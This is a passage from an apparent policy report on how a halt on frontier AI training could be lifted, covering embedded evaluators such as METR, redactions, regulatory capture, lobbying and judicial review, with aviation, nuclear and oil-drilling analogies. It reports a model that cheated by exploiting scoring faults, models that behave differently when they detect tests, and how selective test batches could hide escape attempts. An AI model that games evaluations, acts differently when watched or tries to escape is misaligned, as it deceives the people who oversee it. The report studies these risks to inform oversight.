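| Internal data and interviews | Trends over time, unreleased models, disagreements among staff | Whether the developer selected the data fairly |
| Embedded evaluator | Training and incidents as they happen | Whatever the developer keeps closed |

Even testing a finished model usually requires the developer's cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* lists its evaluations, and only those of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, are marked as having no company involvement. METR tested every OpenAI and Anthropic model on the list in partnership with the company.

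The terms of a review matter as much as what the reviewer sees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto matters, because a reader who sees only favourable reviews can't tell whether a company has suppressed any others.

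### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced better terms on October 15. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

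Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish its review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and what evidence they can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. The last task is the most useful for deciding on a restart, because nobody can yet test the model that the restart will produce.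 But the terms CNA described don't oblige Anthropic to wait for METR's opinion before it resumes pretraining.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about auditing the whole company, but six people might be able to check whether it has met a short list of written conditions for one restart, which is a much smaller job.

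The two reports METR published on November 5 came out of an earlier project, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described as separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

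METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above two times seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

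The public sentence was defensible, but it gave a firmer impression than the private one, and only someone who had read both could have known that. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

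Most of the supporting evidence remains secret. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing parts. McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing what drives the speedup would give other developers a road map.

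That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report. A deciding body would need at least that much access, or it would be relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

A panel would also need time. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its view of what might slow further progress several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, and that in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. A panel that voted after the first batch of documents could have reached a different answer than if it had waited for the last.

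### Who pays, and who might leak

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Donors fund it, and by August 2026 they had committed about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also needs for its other research.

Anthropic pays Accenture, its other embedded evaluator, directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

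Sharing a full safety case also risks leaks, because attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's own hardware, as METR's team does at Anthropic, but the developer then controls the machines its examiners use.

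### What government institutes can see

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, mostly test finished or nearly finished models, by agreement with the developer. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Developers sometimes give the testers versions with the safeguards switched off, so that they can see what a model would do for someone who got past its filters.

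Unlike an evaluator embedded in one company, the institutes can run the same tests on several developers' models and consult government specialists who know classified facts about weapons and cyberattacks. But they do not normally see a company's training data, its monitoring logs or the models it keeps for internal use unless the company offers them. They are therefore much better placed to judge whether a finished model is dangerous than whether its developer should start training the next one.

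The European Commission's AI Office has the legal power to demand more and to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but only once the model is on the European market. Most of the evidence for a restart would come before then.

### One model, three results

Even an outsider who runs the tests may get an unclear answer. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on June 26, 2026, METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The model cheated in some attempts, for example by exploiting faults in a task's scoring. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust.

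The gap arises from how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that would take a person 40 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in four and fails in two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the evaluator ignores the four cheating attempts, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first method and within it under the other two.

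If a law let a developer resume only when its best model had a time horizon below 40 hours, OpenAI could have submitted the 11.3-hour figure and met the condition without saying anything false. METR normally counts cheating as failure, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work. But the model may still be able to do it, and a body that feared losing control of AI might care more about the cheating than about the time horizon. Whoever writes such a condition should decide how to count cheating before anyone sees the results.

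Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The evaluation group Apollo Research raised this concern in 2025 in work covered by eWeek's *AI Caught 'Scheming' on Ethics Test*.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had far more experience than any AI institute when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. American law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the manufacturer pays them. The agency could never hire enough engineers to examine every part itself, and aircraft certified this way had a very good safety record.

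Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. In the original design it could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees each time. Boeing later raised that to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to lower speeds, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change. They agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

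On October 29, 2018, false readings from a sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its working life. On March 10, 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing another 157 people.

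China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union on March 12, and the United States, whose regulator had certified the MAX, on March 13.

The FAA took 20 months to lift the grounding and relied less on Boeing than before. Its own pilots and engineers tested the changes, and it took back the job of approving each new MAX before delivery. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once per event, and airlines had to train pilots in simulators.

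Europe's regulator had largely accepted the American findings in 2017. This time it ran its own review and flight tests. It cleared the MAX two months after the FAA did and added some conditions, including a procedure that let pilots silence a false stall warning. China accepted the design changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX for another 13 months. The pandemic and the trade dispute with the United States make it hard to say how much of that delay was due to safety concerns.

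In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

The second review was clearly better than the first, but it concentrated on the flight controls that had caused the crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the four bolts that held it in place, and Boeing could not find any record of the work. A body reviewing an AI developer after an escape could make a similar mistake by checking the network barriers thoroughly and hardly looking at anything else.

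### Choosing the average at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric agreed in 2011 to shut its Hamaoka nuclear plant in central Japan, and later applied to restart two of the reactors. The plant is on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, so the company had to estimate the strongest shaking the reactors would have to withstand. It told the Nuclear Regulation Authority that it simulated each earthquake 20 times, with random variations, and used the result closest to the average.

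In January 2026 the company admitted that its staff had probably selected the results instead. In some cases they had run many sets of 20 and chosen the set they preferred. In others they had first chosen a result and then assembled 19 more around it, so that it looked like the average. The Authority had broadly accepted the company's estimate in 2023. It learned of the problem in 2025 from a whistleblower, not from its own review, and suspended the review after the company's admission.

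The deception lay in which simulations were selected, so someone who checked each one separately might have found nothing wrong. An AI developer could do the same with test results, without falsifying any. Suppose a model tries to escape in 10 percent of test runs, and the regulator asks for a batch of 20 runs. If the developer runs one batch and submits it, the chance that it contains no escape attempts is about 12 percent. If the developer runs ten batches and submits the one with the fewest attempts, the chance is about 73 percent.

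### Getting better evidence

The deciding body can best protect against selective results by rerunning the tests with its own random choices. Repeating tests costs far less than training a model, and outsiders often find what the developer missed. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's index of its work. But outsiders can't repeat a training run that hasn't happened, and they usually have to test on the developer's machines, where the developer's staff could learn the questions in advance.

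A duty of candour would require a developer to answer questions truthfully and to volunteer anything that might change the decision. After the MAX crashes, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, with penalties for those who knowingly fail to do so. The penalties have to be large enough to deter companies from withholding information. California's AI law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which a company losing $100 million for each week it is stopped would lose in less than two hours. A company also can't disclose what it doesn't know, and a harsh rule could discourage it from looking, so the law should also specify which tests developers have to run.

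Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows but has left out, as one did at Hamaoka. They need someone outside the company to report to. Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the MAX, warned Boeing's leaders about rushed production months before the first crash and asked them to stop the line, but they kept it running. California's AI law protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Whistleblowers may still have to give up their jobs, and perhaps valuable shares, and they are easy to identify when only a few colleagues could have known what they reported.

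Publicly funded testers would not depend on donors or on the companies they examine. Developers could still pay for the testing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, which cannot choose their inspectors. Funding alone would not be enough. The British government already pays for a capable testing institute, which still needs developers' permission to see their models.

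## Pressure and capture

A deciding body can have all the evidence it needs and still lift a halt too early, or keep it too long, under pressure from interested parties. Economists call the extreme case regulatory capture. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the federal board that controlled American airline routes, which had not let any new major carrier start since 1938.

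Capture is easy to allege on Stigler's account, because almost any rule helps some company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for more proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser has to say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry intended and worked for that shift. If a regulator let OpenAI resume training because the company's evidence was good, the decision would not be capture, even though OpenAI would profit.

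### How influence reaches a decision

Money is the most visible channel. It includes lobbying, campaign spending and the fees that some agencies collect from the companies they oversee.

An official may go easy on a company that might hire her later, even if nobody has offered her a job. The evidence on this is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that the prospect of private work generally made them tougher, apparently because they wanted to show off their skill, though some lawyers based in Washington were an exception. Pay at AI companies may make the problem worse. Karpf expects outside evaluators who earn a fifth as much as their colleagues at Anthropic to end up applying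 for jobs there.

An agency can also depend on the industry's expertise, so that it learns about each problem from the company that has it. Officials who work closely with the industry's engineers may come to share their outlook. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture and suggests that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they admire or see as part of their own group. This form of capture is the hardest to prove, because the official sincerely agrees with the industry.

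### Why a halt increases the pressure

Suppose a month's halt costs one developer $2 billion and gives 340 million Americans protection worth $3 billion in total, or about $9 each. The developer could sensibly spend a large sum to end the halt, while few people would write to their senator over $9. The developer can also show its loss in a quarterly report, but nobody can point to the disaster that the halt prevented.

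Finke expects companies to work hard to meet an exit condition, whatever its purpose. If the condition were a low rate of cheating on a particular test, a developer could train its next model to behave well on that test, and the regulator would learn less from the result.

Anthropic's shareholders now have a lot of money at stake. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company raised $81.3 billion. At the end of the first day, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still issue, for example to employees, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Amodei and his six co-founders own about a tenth of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A 10 percent fall from that price would cost them about $15 billion, roughly 7,000 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying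 in the third quarter.

Existing products would still earn money during a training halt. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. But investors are paying for growth, which depends partly on better models. Anthropic also has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and those contracts would presumably stay in force during a halt. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and several other chip companies put another $26 billion into Anthropic when it listed, so a long halt would hurt some of its suppliers as both sellers and shareholders.

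Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may lawfully weigh its stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Shareholders can still sell their shares, and a low share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are partly paid in stock.

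Investors took the first delay calmly. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on November 30, when Amodei's essay announcing the pretraining delay came out. The week before, they had dipped below the $83 offer price. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay, and the delay was only six weeks. A halt of unknown length controlled by someone else would be a much harder test of investors.

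### Lobbying and the midterms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review by the government watchdog POGO. The companies' own filings total only $5.8 million, a difference that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

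Much more money went into the elections. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the investor Marc Andreessen and others, wants light federal rules and spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wants stricter rules and says it spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it goes to elections.

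The election figures, at least for these two networks, don't fit the claim Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But both networks depend largely on people who made their money in technology, and neither campaigns for a long halt.

The donors probably got less than they had hoped for. The two networks spent $21.3 million on one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, lost. They then largely withdrew from competitive races. Shortly before the midterms, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the incoming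 governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, though many had safe seats, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's allies in Congress could matter most for blocking bills. Its spokesman noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Repealing a statutory halt usually would too, but if the halt expired unless Congress renewed it, developers would need only 41 senators to block renewal.

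### Pressure to keep a halt going

Some people would gain from a halt that lasted too long. Finke warns that someone may spend money to keep an agreement in place even after safe development becomes possible.

The company with the best product when a halt begins could keep selling it while its rivals were forbidden to train a better one. Safety organisations have a less obvious interest in a halt continuing, because a group that raises money by arguing for one could lose donors and staff if a panel found that training was safe. But such a group could survive by taking up another cause. The American charity now called the March of Dimes paid for much of the work on the polio vaccine, then turned to birth defects after the vaccine succeeded.

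The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how moral and commercial interests can combine. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the laws removed legal competition. A halt could draw similar support from sincere campaigners and from companies that already had approved models to sell. The campaigners would give the companies a respectable argument without the two groups needing to coordinate.

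Rival governments may also want a halt to last, particularly one that binds only the United States. Suspicions that they are supporting its advocates are hard to prove. In 2014 NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said that Russia was working with environmental groups to oppose fracking and keep Europe dependent on its gas. He offered no public evidence, and the groups denied it. Even if he had been right, Russian support would not have changed the geological facts about fracking. A deciding body should find out who funds an advocate, but it still has to address the advocate's arguments.

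### The charge against Amodei

David Sacks makes the most direct accusation of capture. In October he wrote that Anthropic had drafted a safety bill covering any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is about a hundredth of what leading models use, so he expects the bill to burden smaller developers and favour rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He added that a start-up that only adapted someone else's model of that size would presumably face all the rules. "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious," he wrote after Amodei's November essay, as quoted by OhmyNews, a South Korean news site. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has commercial reasons to want light rules for start-ups.

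He concedes that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, in an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The suspicion extends beyond Trump's allies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

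One reply to the charge that Amodei wants rules to protect his own company is that his November framework, as Parekh summarises it, would cover only companies at or near the frontier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he also warns against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. According to Zvi, he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the law. His position on liability is quite strong evidence in his favour, because an established company that wanted rules to protect itself would normally ask for compliance to count as a defence.

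That answers the charge against the essay better than the one against the draft bill. The draft is probably the one Charlie Bullock criticised as too weak. He and Sacks could both be right, since a law can require little of the leading companies and still cost small ones more than they can afford. The 10^25 threshold proves nothing about motive, however. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above it pose a systemic risk, and Sanders and Casar, who want to stop Anthropic's work altogether, chose it too. California avoids most of the problem for small companies by reserving its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

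Sacks has not met Carpenter and Moss's test. Congress has not passed such a law, so policy has not changed, and Anthropic bears the cost of its own delay in pretraining, which restrains nobody else. But the conflict of interest he identified is real, and it is a good reason for Congress not to let Anthropic draft the threshold.

### Collusion before Fukushima

Japan's parliamentary commission on the Fukushima accident, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, interviewed 1,167 people. It reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator.

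The commission found that regulators had told the utilities they need not plan for a long loss of all electrical power, then asked the utilities to write the justification. By 2006 both the regulator and TEPCO knew that a tsunami that reached the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off its power. The regulator knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but did not order it to act. It also failed to pass on precautions that the United States had adopted after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The commission thought these precautions might have prevented the accident.

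TEPCO resisted new rules through the utilities' trade federation because the rules could interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. This is one of the few cases of alleged capture with evidence of intent, action and effect.

The commission blamed the system rather than a few corrupt officials. It found that the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, staff moved between the two, and everyone had committed themselves to the belief that the reactors were safe. An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology exports, would have a similar conflict. The commission had hindsight and the power to summon witnesses, but without the accident there might have been no investigation.

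### The five bodies compared

| Deciding body | Money | Jobs | Dependence on developers' expertise | Shared outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its revenue and share price | Staff hold shares and want promotion | None, since it employs the experts | Strong, because people who reject the project tend to leave |
| National regulator | Industry fees, or a budget that politicians control | Staff arrive from developers and may return to them | High | Grows with daily contact |
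| Legislature or head of government | Campaign money from both sides | Former members and aides become lobbyists | High, with few technical staff | Weaker, because party and voters matter more |
| Scientific panel | Grants from AI companies or from donors who fear AI | Members may consult for companies or work for safety groups | Low on theory, high on internal records | Strong in a small field, in either direction |
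| International body | Contributions from governments with their own companies to protect | Staff may return to their governments | High unless it has its own inspectors | Members share less, but may share an interest in excluding other countries |

A regulator is open to pressure through every channel, but it is also the easiest body to protect by statute. Legislators are harder to win over when voters are angry. In NBC's election-day exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good, and campaign spending could not hide that from candidates. The same anger could keep a halt in place after the evidence had changed. If a council of two governments decides, lobbyists have to persuade both to end the halt but only one to keep it.

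### What the defences can do

Cooling-off periods bar officials from working for the companies they regulated, usually for a year or two. Japan went further after 2012 and barred its new nuclear regulator's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, with exceptions in the first five years. An AI agency would struggle to hire under such restrictions unless it paid people while they waited to take other jobs. It could afford to if the restrictions covered only the people who judged whether development could restart. Paying 20 people $400,000 a year for two years would cost $16 million, less than the two AI networks spent on the New York primary. The agency would also have to make recruits sell their shares in AI companies, which is simpler for former Anthropic staff now that the company is listed.

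Independent funding matters more when a regulator has few companies to collect fees from. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, got more than a tenth of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual. Banks could choose their regulator by changing their type of charter, and the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office in 2007. Washington Mutual failed the next year, and Congress later abolished the Office. With only about five frontier developers, a fee on each approved training run would give an agency a financial reason to end a halt. A fixed levy that continued during the halt would remove that reason. Legislators who disliked a decision could still cut the agency's budget, so a statute would need to set its funding several years ahead.

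If the agency publishes its reasons, specialists can compare its decision with the evidence, which makes it harder for the agency to give in to pressure unnoticed. This safeguard is weaker if the applicant supplies the reasoning, as Japan's utilities did on power failures. The agency should therefore also publish records of its contacts with developers, campaigners and politicians, and say who drafted what. Japan's present regulator holds most of its meetings in public and publishes records of its discussions with utilities.

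Recording dissent takes almost no effort, and a member who objects can tell outsiders where to look for problems, as Asselstine did over Three Mile Island. But published votes let a developer, a campaign group or a president see which members to reward or replace. Long, fixed terms reduce that danger if the law also forbids reappointment and protects members from dismissal over their votes.

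## What courts can overturn

A developer can go to court if a regulator refuses to lift a halt, and people who think a regulator lifted one too early sometimes can too. In judicial review, judges examine whether a public body had the power it used, followed the right procedure and gave adequate reasons. They are not supposed to ask whether they would have made the same decision.

If a court strikes down the halt itself, the developer can resume training. More often, the developer would be challenging an agency's refusal to lift the halt, and even if it won, the court would usually send the decision back to that agency.

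| What the court does | Developer attacks a refusal to lift | Citizens or rivals attack a lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the decision | The agency must decide again, and the halt continues meanwhile | The halt returns |
| Demands better reasons but leaves the decision in force | The halt continues | Training continues |
| Makes a temporary order before the full hearing | Training may resume, if the judge suspends the halt | Training stops until the judge rules |
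| Sets a deadline for a decision | The agency must answer, but may still refuse | No use, since the agency has already decided |

### Getting into court

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A halted developer can easily show this because the order names it and costs it money. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court wrote that standing is usually "substantially more difficult" to show for someone challenging the government's treatment of somebody else.

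Opponents of lifting a halt would have trouble showing standing to sue, which requires that the decision injure them. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that doctors who opposed abortion lacked standing to challenge the FDA's relaxation of its restrictions on an abortion pill, because they neither used nor prescribed the pill and the change did not injure them. Medical associations that had joined the suit pointed to the money they had spent opposing the FDA, but the Court replied that a group cannot "spend its way into standing".

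People who fear an escaped model could argue that a restart endangers them personally and that they should therefore be allowed to sue. In 2006 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from an environmental group challenging a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, though it then ruled against the group. The rule raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000, which implied two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members. If a restart had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would be 20 times as high as in the pesticide case. But the judges in 2006 had a usable figure for the risk, whereas estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of more than 100.

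Rivals may find it easier to sue. In 2009 President Obama lifted limits on federal funding for research with human embryonic stem cells. Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells sued, and an appeals court let the case proceed because they would face more competition for grants. In August 2010 a judge stopped the funding, ruling that Congress had forbidden the government to pay for research that destroys embryos. The appeals court suspended his order 17 days later, and the government eventually won. A developer could make the same argument about competition if a regulator let a rival resume first, though it would also have to show that the law was meant to protect interests like its own.

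If a president left a halt in law but did not enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok law, the halt's supporters might be unable to challenge that in court. The Supreme Court ruled in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

### What an American judge asks

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained the test in 1983, in a case the insurer State Farm brought after the government withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. The car safety agency failed because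 it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

The government had asked for a less demanding test because it was withdrawing a rule rather than making one. The Court refused, so an agency must justify lifting a halt as fully as imposing one. The Court added in 2009 that an agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but must explain more when its new findings contradict its old ones. England's lifting of its fracking moratorium might have passed this test, because Rees-Mogg admitted that the government was accepting more risk.

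Judges defer to agencies much less on what a statute means than on technical findings. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide the meaning for themselves. Suppose a law allowed a halt while a model posed an "impending" catastrophic risk, the word used in the FRONTIER Act's definition. An agency might think "impending" covered a danger five years away, while a judge might think it meant weeks. The halt would then end, even if the judge accepted all of the agency's technical findings. Congress can reduce this problem by defining its terms or expressly giving the agency discretion.

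Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of great economic and political importance. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended a federal moratorium on evictions during the pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control had relied on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court thought that law was too weak a basis for a nationwide moratorium. John Villasenor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, predicted in 2023 that any moratorium on training large models would face an immediate court challenge. A halt based on the Defense Production Act would be an obvious target for such a challenge.

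The doctrine can also stop an agency from lifting too much of a restriction. In 2023 the Court ruled that the education secretary's power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let him cancel about $430 billion of debt. An official with power to adjust a compute threshold could probably not use it to abolish the halt.

### When the agency does not answer

American courts can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, though they normally cannot tell it what to decide. They consider how long the agency has taken, any deadline Congress set, the effect on health, and the agency's other work.

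The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exile group, asked the State Department in 2008 to remove it from the American list of terrorist organisations. The department refused, and in 2010 a federal appeals court told it to reconsider. Congress had allowed 180 days for such requests, but by June 2012 the Secretary of State had still not decided. The court gave her four months and said it would cancel the listing itself if she missed the deadline. She removed the group that September.

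The judges reversed the default, so the listing would lapse if nobody acted. If a court did the same with an AI halt, training could restart without anyone having decided it was safe. A statute could forbid courts from using that remedy and still let them set deadlines.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous oil spill. On May 28 Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells, including 33 that already had permits, for six months.

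The Interior Department's report claimed that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed its recommendations. The experts had reviewed the safety proposals, but the draft they saw proposed a pause only on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. Officials added the blanket moratorium later. Eight of the experts consulted publicly disagreed with it, writing that it would "not measurably reduce further risk" and might hurt the economy more than the spill did, according to a statement at a U.S. House hearing.

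Salazar apologised to them. The department's inspector general later found that a White House edit had created the false impression (Los Angeles Times, *Interior Department report on oil drilling moratorium misleading*, 2010). She did not find that the department had definitely broken the law on the quality of government information (OHS Online, *New Debate Over Administration's Gulf Drilling Ban*, 2010).

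Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued on June 7. Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium 15 days later. His opinion in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010) criticised the claim about the experts but rested mainly on gaps in the government's reasoning. The report discussed the dangers of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the moratorium began at 500 feet. Nobody had analysed the hazards at the 33 permitted wells, although most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. Salazar had apparently not considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules.

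Feldman asked whether all airplanes were dangerous because one was. David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, used the same comparison to defend the deepwater drilling moratorium. He said that after a 747 crash, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it found the cause (Earthjustice, *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*). Regulators grounded every 737 MAX in 2019, but those aircraft shared the same software. An agency that halted all frontier training after an escape at OpenAI would need some evidence that Google's and Anthropic's systems had similar weaknesses.

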